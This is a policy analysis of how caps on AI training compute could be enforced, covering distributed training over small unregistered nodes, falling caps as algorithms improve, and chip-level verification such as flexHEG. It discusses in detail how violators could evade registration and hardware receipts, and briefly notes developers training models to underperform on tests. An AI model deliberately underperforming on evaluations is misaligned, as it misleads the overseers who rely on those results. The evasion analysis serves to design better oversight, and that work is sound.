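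The run would perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days, using the ordinary method of exchanging gradients after every batch. Each batch would take 4.8 seconds to process, and exchanging its gradients would take about 0.2 seconds. The exchanges would add at most five days to the run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, but its links would need about 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable.

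Dividing a run this way does not hide it. The smallest site would draw 300 megawatts, 30 times the power of the data centres that satellites can probably find. It could also pass 10²⁷ FLOP by itself in the 100 days. The authority would need to add up the compute used at all of a company's sites, because a rule that checked each building separately would miss most of the run. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses and to divide runs only when they cannot get enough power in one place.

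Sites just too small for satellites to find reliably are more troubling. If the loss Epoch AI reports for eight sites grows with the number of sites as Epoch suggests, a violator would need about 14 sites with 10,000 H100s each to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. Those 140,000 chips would be worth over $4 billion, so sales records might reveal the project even if satellites did not.

### The gap in MIRI's draft agreement

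The draft by Scher and colleagues requires owners to register any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together over any network. A secret network of small nodes would therefore be illegal however slow its links are. It would be hard to prove that a node belonged to such a network, because an inspector who found one would see only a small set of chips on an ordinary connection.

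Robi Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, built a simulator to find out whether such nodes could train a large model together. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) summarised the findings in April, and the full paper, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, followed in May. The simulator gives each node at most 16 H100-equivalents, a connection of 100 megabits a second and about two years to train. It then estimates how much of the work is useful:

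useful compute = operations performed × η × χ

The factor η (eta) covers the losses from exchanging updates rarely, compressing them and letting the copies drift apart. The factor χ (chi) covers the loss from training a model that is too small for the amount of compute, which happens because each node has limited memory. The targets below count compute after the first loss, and the last column subtracts both:

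| Target | Nodes | η | Hardware cost | Useful compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | 0.80 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | 0.37 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | 0.15 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | 0.39 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Spreading a run over many sites is very wasteful for large runs but only slightly wasteful for small ones. The 75,000 H100s in the last row could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in less than three weeks in a single data centre, at 40% utilisation in an 8-bit format. If they were spread over many sites and connected by the internet, they would take up to two years, and the resulting model would be only as good as one from a well-planned run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

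The simulator is based on experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and no more than 16 copies. Its conclusions extrapolate from these results by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of copies. The paper acknowledges substantial uncertainty above 10²⁶ FLOP. It also assumes the violator has enough good training data and no node falls behind, both of which favour the violator. On the other hand, the original version assumed that nodes could compress their updates only 16-fold, while Covenant-72B achieved 146-fold compression with little loss.

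The simulator is most trustworthy at 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap MIRI proposes, because that estimate needs the least extrapolation. Two nodes are well within the range researchers have tested, and the simulated model, with 91 billion parameters, is only slightly larger than Covenant-72B. Covenant's participants also had nodes of about the right size, each with eight B200s, or roughly 18 H100-equivalents.

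### What the memory limit changes

MIRI responded by revising the definition of a cluster. Owners would now also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips), which is the amount on 16 H100s. Fifty A100s are about as fast as 16 H100s but have more than three times the memory, so under the old definition an unregistered node could hold a much larger model. The new limit reduces the largest model that fits on one unregistered node from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion.

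MIRI said in April that this nearly doubles the violator's cost and requires five times as many nodes. The May paper repeats the fivefold figure but estimates that a 10²⁵ run would cost roughly 50% more. These figures are hard to reconcile for the 34-node run, because five times as many nodes would be 170, but a budget 50% larger would buy only about 57 nodes of 16 H100s.

The revision would not prevent the cheapest 10²⁴ FLOP run, which already uses two nodes of 16 H100s. Each node is exactly at the memory limit, so neither would have to register.

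### Could the network stay secret?

MIRI argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of nodes, with technicians visiting each one, and that somebody would surely report it. The simulator's own results support this only for very large runs. To see the difference, apply the invented 1% chance of a report from the earlier example to one person at each node:

| Cap | Nodes needed | Chance of at least one report |
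|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 47,000 or more | Over 99.9% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 57–170 with the memory limit | 44–82% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | 2% |

The paper does not simulate 10²⁷ FLOP, so the first row uses ten times the paper's node count for 10²⁶. The chances would be lower if one technician looked after several nodes. Even so, the reply is convincing for a cap of 10²⁷, but it is meant to defend a cap of 10²⁴, to which it is almost irrelevant.

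A violator with less time would need a larger network. The paper argues that its conclusions would still hold under a six-month limit, but its smallest networks would not finish in time. Based on the simulator's figures, a six-month run would need about nine nodes to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and, under the old definition, more than 600 to reach 10²⁵. If an authority makes long projects risky, violators would therefore have to involve more people and buy more chips.

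The size at which owners must register a cluster matters as much as the cap. Aguirre's plan has a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP but requires reports only on clusters above about 1,000 H100s. The same extrapolation from Epoch AI's figures suggests that about 230 sites of that size could break the cap in a year. That would be a big project, but it would need far fewer sites than tens of thousands.

### Countermeasures

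*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* rates six countermeasures. The ratings are judgements, not results of trials:

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
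| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

The paper recommends all but the first two. Internet providers cannot read encrypted traffic, and the nodes send less data than many households could send. Slowing everyone's internet enough to hinder the run would be politically unacceptable.

A registry is more promising because a divided run needs more chips than a run in one place. Financial investigators could also look for the chip purchases, as they look for money laundering. Both methods work best against large projects. A private company would have trouble hiding $441 million of hardware. But two nodes cost $1.6 million and contain 32 H100s in total, and inspectors sampling a registry of millions of chips would probably not notice that 32 were missing.

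Inspecting one site can expose others, since a node may contain evidence about the rest of the network. Such inspections have a precedent in the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which gave each country the right to 18 short-notice inspections a year of the other's nuclear sites. But recent versions of DiLoCo keep training when some nodes drop out, so the paper recommends coordinating inspections across a suspected network instead of visiting one site at a time.

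Better training methods also weaken the safeguard that Scher and Thiergart proposed for known data centres, which is to keep the links between pods of chips slow. In the earlier example, sending the gradients of a model with 405 billion parameters over a one-gigabit link took 1.8 hours. Covenant's compression would cut that to about 90 seconds, and the pods would exchange updates less often. Nobody has published a run of that size using this method, but an authority should not rely on slow links alone.

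### Is the threat remote?

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish runs that one organisation coordinates across several sites from runs that volunteers share without a central coordinator. They warn that both make it easier to divide work among cloud companies and stay below a reporting threshold. With a volunteer network, there could also be nobody the authority can order to stop, though no such network was fully decentralised when they wrote. They also see benefits, including letting people train on private data without handing it over and weakening the largest companies' control of AI.

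They expect the biggest companies to stay ahead and export controls to remain useful, and they do not conclude that limits on compute are obsolete. The new methods change where the chips can be, but a large run still needs a great many of them.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer, for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, that fears of governments losing track of frontier training were overstated, because only around a dozen companies own enough computing power for it, even across several locations. The article adds that connecting small sites would require large fibre-optic projects, which governments could easily track. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told Transformer that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible.

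Participants in Covenant-72B's training used ordinary internet connections, which weakens the argument about fibre. The argument about ownership still holds for frontier models, but it does little to show that a strict cap could be enforced, because far more than a dozen organisations can afford two nodes. Epoch AI similarly concludes that internet training limits how small a model regulators can control if enforcement depends on finding large data centres.

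Transformer's article also warns that the optimistic view could become outdated because reinforcement learning needs fewer exchanges between chips than pre-training. Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 nodes in its INTELLECT-2 run, and the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model.

The MIRI draft has another gap in its rules on post-training. It forbids more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on existing models, but a single node of 16 H100s, too small to require registration, would pass that limit in about six months at 40% utilisation, without exchanging any data with another site.

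## How fast must a cap fall as algorithms improve?

A cap that stays at 10²⁵ FLOP allows more capable models every year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. To keep a given capability out of reach, the authority has to lower the cap, and with each reduction a violator needs fewer chips to exceed it. How long a cap stays enforceable therefore depends on how fast algorithms improve. Researchers' central estimates of that rate range from about twofold to sixtyfold a year.

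### The formula

The algorithmic efficiency gain, g, is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. The name is a little misleading, since better training data counts too. To hold capability constant:

cap after t years = first cap ÷ gᵗ

If g is 3, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP has to fall to 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two.

An authority could also leave the cap where it is and accept some progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combined the results of 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held fixed, better algorithms would have added about 0.3 units a year. On these figures, a fixed cap would slow progress by a little under half. But the estimate of 0.3 could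 be anything from 0.1 to 0.5, so a fixed cap might prevent most of the growth or hardly any of it.

### How large is g?

Estimates of g differ partly because some measure progress at the frontier and others measure catch-up. Frontier progress is how much algorithmic improvements help developers reach capabilities that nobody has reached before. Catch-up is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Catch-up can be faster because later developers can learn from the earlier model. For example, DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute.

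Policy papers most often cite a 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 3 each year. The estimate covers only pre-training between 2012 and 2023, so it leaves out most of what developers have since gained from post-training. A recalculation with newer data gave a range of 1.5 to 64.

The 2025 paper starts from a simple relationship:

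capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained several sizes of each with the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly saving in compute, g, was a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. The weak point is the estimate of k, which is based on only 12 models. Using Llama 2 alone gives a g of 4, Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Tracking the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models gave a g of about 9.

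MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures catch-up directly, using models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it takes the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model and fits a line through them. The median rate is 16× per year. An average that gives more weight to the levels with better data is about 60×, but the weights are subjective. MIRI's overall guess for the following year was 20×, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2× and 200×.

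The rates at individual levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and a commenter on LessWrong took this spread as a sign that the method is unreliable. The commenter also suspected that two models known for using a lot of compute, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, had inflated the result. MIRI removed both and got rates of 16-fold and 44-fold. Comparing two models from the Chinese company Alibaba also suggests fast catch-up. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, efficiency would improve about fortyfold in a year.

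Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these estimates and gives a best guess of 10, including post-training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. It calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", but argues that different methods all point to gains of several times a year.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025) reach a lower figure from experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold over roughly a decade, which Epoch AI converts to 2.23-fold a year for runs of about 10²³ FLOP. Their experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the result depends on extrapolating by a factor of about 100,000 or more.

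The table applies each central estimate to a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP:

| Estimate | g | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time for one H100 to reach the 3-year cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.23 | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 9.0 × 10²³ | 72 years |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 30 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² | 3.7 years |
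| Epoch AI | 10 | 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 10²² | 292 days |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 6.3 × 10²³ | 3.9 × 10²² | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 71 days |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 32 hours |

The bottom rows are probably too pessimistic by the third year. MIRI's data cover only about two and a half years, and gains that rapid are unlikely to last long enough for one chip to do in 32 hours what recently took a large cluster. Gundlach and colleagues also find that efficiency gains are smaller for smaller runs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of progress may have brought only a twentyfold gain, or a factor of about 1.35 a year. If so, g would shrink as the cap fell.

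Which estimate to use depends on the cap. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP was above the training compute of every existing model when he proposed it. A violator would have had no stronger model to imitate, so the frontier estimates of about 3 to 9 are more relevant. The MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ is below the training compute of many existing models. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. Anyone can download both, and a violator could use them as teachers, so the faster catch-up rates are a real concern for the draft.

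### When a falling cap meets the detection limit

A site with 10,000 H100s, roughly the smallest that satellites can probably find if nobody is hiding it, performs about 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. A cap of 10²⁷ is eight times higher, so it needs to fall only eightfold before one site at the detection limit could break it within a year:

time left = ln(first cap ÷ yearly compute at the detection limit) ÷ ln(g)

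For g = 3, this is ln(8) ÷ ln(3), or 1.9 years.

Better chips shorten the time further, because a site just below the detection limit can then do more computing with the same power. Gundlach and colleagues equate Moore's law, the long-running trend in chip improvement, with a 32-fold gain over ten years, or about 1.41 a year. If computing per watt grew at that rate, the authority would have to divide by ln(1.41 × g) instead:

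| g | Time left with today's chips | Time left with improving chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 6 | 1.2 years | 1.0 year |
| 10 | 0.9 years | 0.8 years |
| 16 | 0.75 years | 0.7 years |
| 60 | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |

Better chips matter most when algorithms improve slowly. If the violator trained in an 8-bit format, which doubles the site's speed, only a factor of four would separate the cap from the detection limit. At g = 6, that would leave about nine months even without better chips.

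A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is therefore fairly easy to police by satellite at first, but may stay that way for only a year or two. After that, the authority could keep lowering the cap and rely on chip registries and informants to find violators, or stop lowering it and accept more capable models.

The lower caps are already below the satellite limit, but they have a similar problem with registration. A violator with a year to train needs about 80 H100s to break the 10²⁴ cap in the MIRI draft, five times the largest cluster that owners may leave unregistered. This margin lasts about a year and a half at g = 3 and less than 11 months at g = 6. After that, the registration limit would have to fall too, and at g = 3 it would go from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years. Scher and colleagues warn that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt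 that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

### Schedule, index or committee

The simplest way to lower a cap is to write a schedule into the law. At g = 6, the cap would halve about every four and a half months. Developers could plan around the schedule, and nobody would need to test a model. But legislators would have to fix g in advance. If the schedule assumed 6 and the true figure was 3, the cap would be eight times too strict after three years. If the true figure was 16, it would be 19 times too lax.

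An indexed cap would follow measured progress instead. The authority would test new models, compare their scores with the compute used to train them, estimate g and lower the cap accordingly. This brings back the model evaluation that a compute cap was meant to avoid. It is a less demanding kind of evaluation, since the authority would need a measure of general capability and not a reliable test for one dangerous ability. But it has several of the same weaknesses:

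- **Tests wear out.** Models reach top scores on most benchmarks within months or years, so the authority would have to keep replacing the tests without changing what the index means.
- **Developers can manipulate the results.** A company that wanted a higher cap could train its models to do badly on the tests. A company that trained its models specifically for the tests would make progress look faster than it was.
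- **Secret methods do not appear.** The index would reflect only the models that the authority could test, while a violator might have better algorithms.
- **The cap reduces the evidence.** If developers trained fewer large models, there would be fewer results from which to estimate g.

The index could also react to changes that had not happened. Ho and colleagues simulated AI progress to test whether their method could detect a sudden doubling of its speed. With moderate noise, it did so within two to three months. But when there was no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating such a signal as a reason to investigate. That is sensible for a monitoring tool, but it means the law should not lower the cap automatically in response.

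The remaining option is to let an expert body decide. Erben and colleagues favour this for the EU's reporting threshold, with reviews twice a year. A permanent staff could build up expertise and respond quickly to a breakthrough. But developers would find it harder to plan, and could time their disclosures to influence the decision. Under a hard cap, the body would also need to allow for progress between reviews. At g = 6, a cap that was right on the day of one review would be 2.4 times too high by the next, six months later.

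A committee that cannot agree leaves the cap unchanged, and an unchanged cap becomes more permissive every month. This could easily happen under the MIRI draft, which would let either the United States or China veto a lasting change. Under a schedule, by contrast, the cap keeps falling unless the members agree to stop it. The best arrangement is probably a schedule with a moderate g, which an expert body could speed up or slow down after looking at the test results. The law would also have to specify which cap applies to a run already under way. Large runs take months, so the fairest choice is the cap in force when the run began.

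### Why a reporting threshold can rise

Erben and colleagues would raise the EU's threshold over time. They advise using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that regulators can examine those closely. The compute used for the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold meant to identify the leaders has to rise with it. They also argue that regulators can assess only so many models, and that society may learn to cope with a capability that once seemed dangerous.

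They acknowledge that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but would lower it only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would cover many older models that have turned out to be harmless.

If a threshold that rises 4.5-fold a year and a cap that falls sixfold a year both start at 10²⁵ FLOP, then after three years the threshold will be at 9.1 × 10²⁶ and the cap at 4.6 × 10²², about 20,000 times lower. They move in opposite directions because they serve different purposes. The EU's threshold is meant to identify whichever models are ahead at the time, while a hard cap has to exclude the same capability every year, however many developers could reach it.

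This also means that regulators cannot adjust a cap with the EU's methods. One option Erben and colleagues discuss is to keep the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If a hard cap followed that rule, the largest legal run would be at the cap, so each review would cut the cap tenfold, whether or not algorithms had improved.

### Sudden gains

Algorithmic progress comes partly in jumps, and a steady g averages over them. The best-known jump is the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it reduced the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the usual rate. A single advance of that size would use up nearly all of the eightfold margin between a cap of 10²⁷ and the detection limit.

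Gundlach and colleagues attribute an even larger share of the total gain, 72%, to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. They measured this share on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of compute. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help large runs more than small ones. In one comparison, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

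This makes jumps hard to foresee, because a method that looks unremarkable in a small experiment may be very valuable in a large one. An authority could prepare by setting the first cap perhaps ten times lower than it thinks necessary. For a cap of 10²⁷, however, that margin would lower it to 10²⁶, which is below the satellite limit.

### Gains from post-training and inference

Developers can also improve a model after pre-training, often with little extra compute. A review cited by Epoch AI found that individual post-training techniques usually improved performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. The first "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before answering, brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. Most estimates of g capture these gains only partly, because developers publish little about their post-training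 compute.

The MIRI draft tries to contain this by separately limiting further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. The limit is strict by recent standards. If DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total and a fifth of that was post-training, the post-training used 8 × 10²³, eight times the limit. But post-training methods are also becoming more efficient, by a factor of three each year according to an informal estimate that Anthropic gave without explaining how it was derived. At that rate, the improvement R1 got from post-training would be achievable within the limit after 1.9 years, unless the authority lowered this limit as well.

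A cap on training also doesn't stop a company from using more inference compute, for instance by letting a model reason for longer, or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best answer. Aguirre's speed limit on AI systems in use would restrict only how fast a system could do this. Scher and colleagues focus on training and want to prevent anyone from training a model that could cause a catastrophe when used. Once such a model existed, they write, governments would have to control inference too, which would be more invasive.

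The cost of inference offers only limited protection. MIRI cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. A violator that could not afford to train a model might easily afford to run one for a long time.

### Hooker's critique

These trends are central to computer scientist Sara Hooker's well-known critique, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that governments' existing compute thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. She says the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Smaller models often outperform larger ones, and much of the improvement comes from better data and from techniques that training compute does not measure.

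Erben and colleagues accept much of this. They report that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, but still regard compute as the best proxy available before a model is released. The EU's threshold does not have to be perfect, because the European Commission can also classify models below it as systemic risks.

That defence works much better for a reporting threshold than for a hard cap. A regulator that misses a dangerous small model can add it to the list later, but a cap has failed once somebody has trained the model. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that compute-based rules would fail altogether if developers stopped training larger models and instead improved existing ones with little compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025. Epoch AI later observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which makes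 Hooker's objection harder to dismiss.

Her critique does not show that compute is irrelevant. Within each Llama generation, where the methods were the same, more compute produced a more capable model. A cap can therefore still limit a developer with a given set of algorithms, but the authority has to keep reassessing how good developers' algorithms are.

### Restricting research

The MIRI draft would also ban some AI research to slow algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but consider it necessary here. Besides steady progress and sudden jumps, they worry about entirely different approaches to AI that might need far less compute than today's. A cap at any level would do little against those. They want the ban to be narrow, and point to existing limits on nuclear and chemical weapons research as precedents.

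Even a partly successful ban could let the cap fall much more slowly. If it reduced g from 3 to 1.5, a cap of 10²⁷ would take about five years to reach the detection limit instead of 1.9. At 1.2, it would take more than 11 years. These rates are illustrative, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave it to future research to estimate how much a ban would slow progress.

The case for a ban becomes stronger if AI systems take over AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a feedback loop in which AI systems improve their own software, which makes them better at improving it further. If this worked, AI could become extremely powerful very quickly without more hardware. The Epoch AI essay gives about a 15% chance to something like a 100,000-fold software gain in a year. That would reduce the compute needed for a 10²⁷ FLOP model to 10²² FLOP,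 which one H100 can perform in under ten months.

There is also evidence that a cap would itself slow algorithmic research. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by University of Chicago researchers, who found that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. If that is still true, a cap that forbids large experiments would also make another advance as large as the transformer harder to find, and a separate ban on research would add less. But a cap of 10²⁷ would allow very large experiments, so this effect should be much stronger under a low cap. Slowing research also offers no protection against methods that developers have already discovered but not yet used at full scale.

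Deciding what to ban is also difficult. Epoch AI suspects that most of the recent gains came from better data, not better algorithms. Companies now spend billions of dollars on data, and much of the work is writing, filtering and checking examples. A ban limited to algorithms would miss this work, and extending it to data would affect far more people than the specialists whom Scher and colleagues want to monitor. Forbidden research would also be hard to separate from useful work, because a method that lets developers train models with less compute can help both a hospital building a small diagnostic model and a violator trying to stay under the cap.

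## What would mechanisms built into chips add, and when could they be ready?

Lower caps on training compute can be broken with fewer chips, so methods that depend on detecting large-scale activity become less effective as the cap falls. Mechanisms built into chips avoid this problem because they can record the work of one chip as well as that of 100,000. They could also prove how much compute went into a model without revealing anything else about it. Chips on sale today can do only part of this, and mechanisms secure and detailed enough to enforce a cap would probably take four to eight years to develop and deploy widely.

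### Four things a chip could do

**A chip could prove roughly where it is.** A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. Light covers about 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that answers within that time is at most 1,500 km away. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. Real signals travel more slowly and by indirect routes, so the check usually shows only which country the chip is in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years. Scher and Thiergart explain that the weak point is the key, because anyone who extracted it could put it in another device near the landmark and take the chip anywhere.

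**Sign a record of its work.** The same kind of key can sign a record of what the chip has done. Anyone can then check that the record came from that chip and that nobody has altered it. Engineers call this attestation. To enforce a cap, the record would have to include how many operations the chip performed and which model they were for.

**A chip could stop when its licence expires.** It would run only while it held a valid permission signed by an authority. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that expiry is the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely, because its owner could block an order to stop. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, so a 90-day licence would let them do about three times the computation allowed by a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. A licence could instead grant a fixed amount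 of computation, which the chip would deduct as it worked. One design would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each able to halt part of it. Together they would take up less than 1% of an H100.

**A chip could count its operations and halt at a limit.** The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, not to resist tampering. Even a secure counter would not be enough if it covered only one chip. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP divided among 10,000 chips is 10²¹ FLOP each, about a month's work. A counter set at that level would also stop a chip that had spent the month answering customers' questions. A violator with 20,000 chips could still finish a forbidden run before any counter reached its limit. The chips therefore have to record which operations went into which model.

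### How the flexHEG design would count a run

Petrie and colleagues propose a design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. Each AI chip, or a small group of them, would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which would handle everything going in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would wipe the secret keys and could also disable the chip permanently. The design would be open source so that rival governments could search it for backdoors.

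When a chip sends out an intermediate result, such as a set of gradients, its guarantee processor attaches a signed "receipt" for the compute that produced it. The receiving chip adds its own compute to the receipt and passes it on. At the end of training, the receipts lead back to the random numbers the model started from. The final receipt can show only that the total is below the cap, which keeps the exact figure secret.

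If the receipts held only running totals, the chips would count the same work repeatedly. Suppose two chips each do one unit of work between exchanges, and each then adds the other's total to its own. After the first exchange both show 2, which is correct. After the second they show 6 instead of 4, and after the tenth they show 2,046 instead of 20. A large run can need hundreds of thousands of exchanges.

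*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) avoids this by logging FLOP separately for each session on each chip. In the example, the receipt would list 10 units for chip A and 10 for chip B, however often the two had exchanged results. If the run moved to chip C, the list would go with it, and C would add an entry for its own work.

The guarantee processor could also block any step that would take a model over the cap, including merging two models that are each within it. A company could prove it had broken no rule by combining the receipts for everything its chips did, including idle time. These receipts would account for compute far more reliably than logs the company writes itself.

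Some ways around the count would remain. A violator could do part of the work on ordinary chips and disguise the result as training data. The receipts could include a fingerprint of all outside data to help auditors later, but they would still have to ask where the data came from. A developer could also take a finished model off the monitored chips and continue training it elsewhere. Petrie and colleagues doubt that this would improve the model more than a further tenfold increase in compute would, and they suggest cautious limits on which models may leave the monitored chips. Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, that could mean keeping any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP on those chips.

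Caps are harder to enforce on models made of many separately trained parts. The parts of a mixture-of-experts system barely communicate, so the chips training one part have no straightforward way to detect that it belongs to a larger model. Petrie and colleagues propose that developers describe their training runs to a regulator, who could look for suspiciously similar ones.

FlexHEG began as an idea for chips that would enforce the rules entirely by themselves and report to nobody. Petrie and colleagues gave this up, at least for early versions, partly because nobody could justify so much trust in a new technology. They expect that inspectors would still have to visit some chips and would need a registry of owners and locations to do so. Early chip mechanisms would therefore supplement a registry and inspections.

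### Twenty mechanisms, four grades

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* grades 20 mechanisms by how ready they are. Despite the title, many of them work outside the chip, and the table separates these from the rest. Several mechanisms appear twice because one version is more advanced than another:

| Grade | Outside the chip | On the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable: prototypes or products work | Cloud records, workload classification with cooperative operators, power monitoring, trade data, inspections, cloud access control, export controls, licensing based on reports | None |
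| Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research | Customer checks, chip registries, workload classification that resists evasion, external limits on networks, supply-chain controls | Location checks by software, attestation with existing commercial features |
| Requires research and development: plausible, but without a working prototype | – | FLOP counters, proof of how a model was trained, flexHEG, attestation that can withstand a state, off-switches, remote disabling, licences enforced by hardware |
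| Speculative: a concept only | – | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval, limits on links between chips |

The paper's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty between rivals would depend on most, which are counters, proof of training and enforcement by hardware, are among the least mature. The mechanisms ready now mostly suit a national regulator, which can demand records and punish falsification.

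The grades are one researcher's reading of the literature, not test results. Where sources disagreed, the researcher chose the more cautious grade. The grades also cover only the technology. The paper puts remote disabling in the third row on technical grounds but calls it politically speculative, because few countries would accept a foreign off-switch.

### What exists at the end of 2026

The most useful feature on current chips is confidential computing, which cloud companies sell to keep customers' data private. On the H100, it relies on keys fused into the chip at manufacture. The chip starts only with firmware that Nvidia has signed, and it can prove to an outsider which firmware it is running. According to a RAND study quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

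They also worked on only one chip at a time as of April 2025, according to Petrie and colleagues, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would cover several. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed this as the central limitation a year later, but it relied on Petrie and colleagues for the point and may not reflect newer chips. A training run near any of the proposed caps uses many chips, so proof that covers only one is of little use for enforcement.

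Start-ups are building on these features. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* describes software from Lucid Computing that runs in the protected area of a chip. It is meant to give a yes-or-no answer about whether the chip is running a particular model or being used for training. If it works as described, it would help distinguish training from inference, but the article reports no test against an operator trying to cheat.

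Location checks are closest to wide use. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated the signal-delay method on H100s. Two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* say Alphabet already tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to guard against theft.

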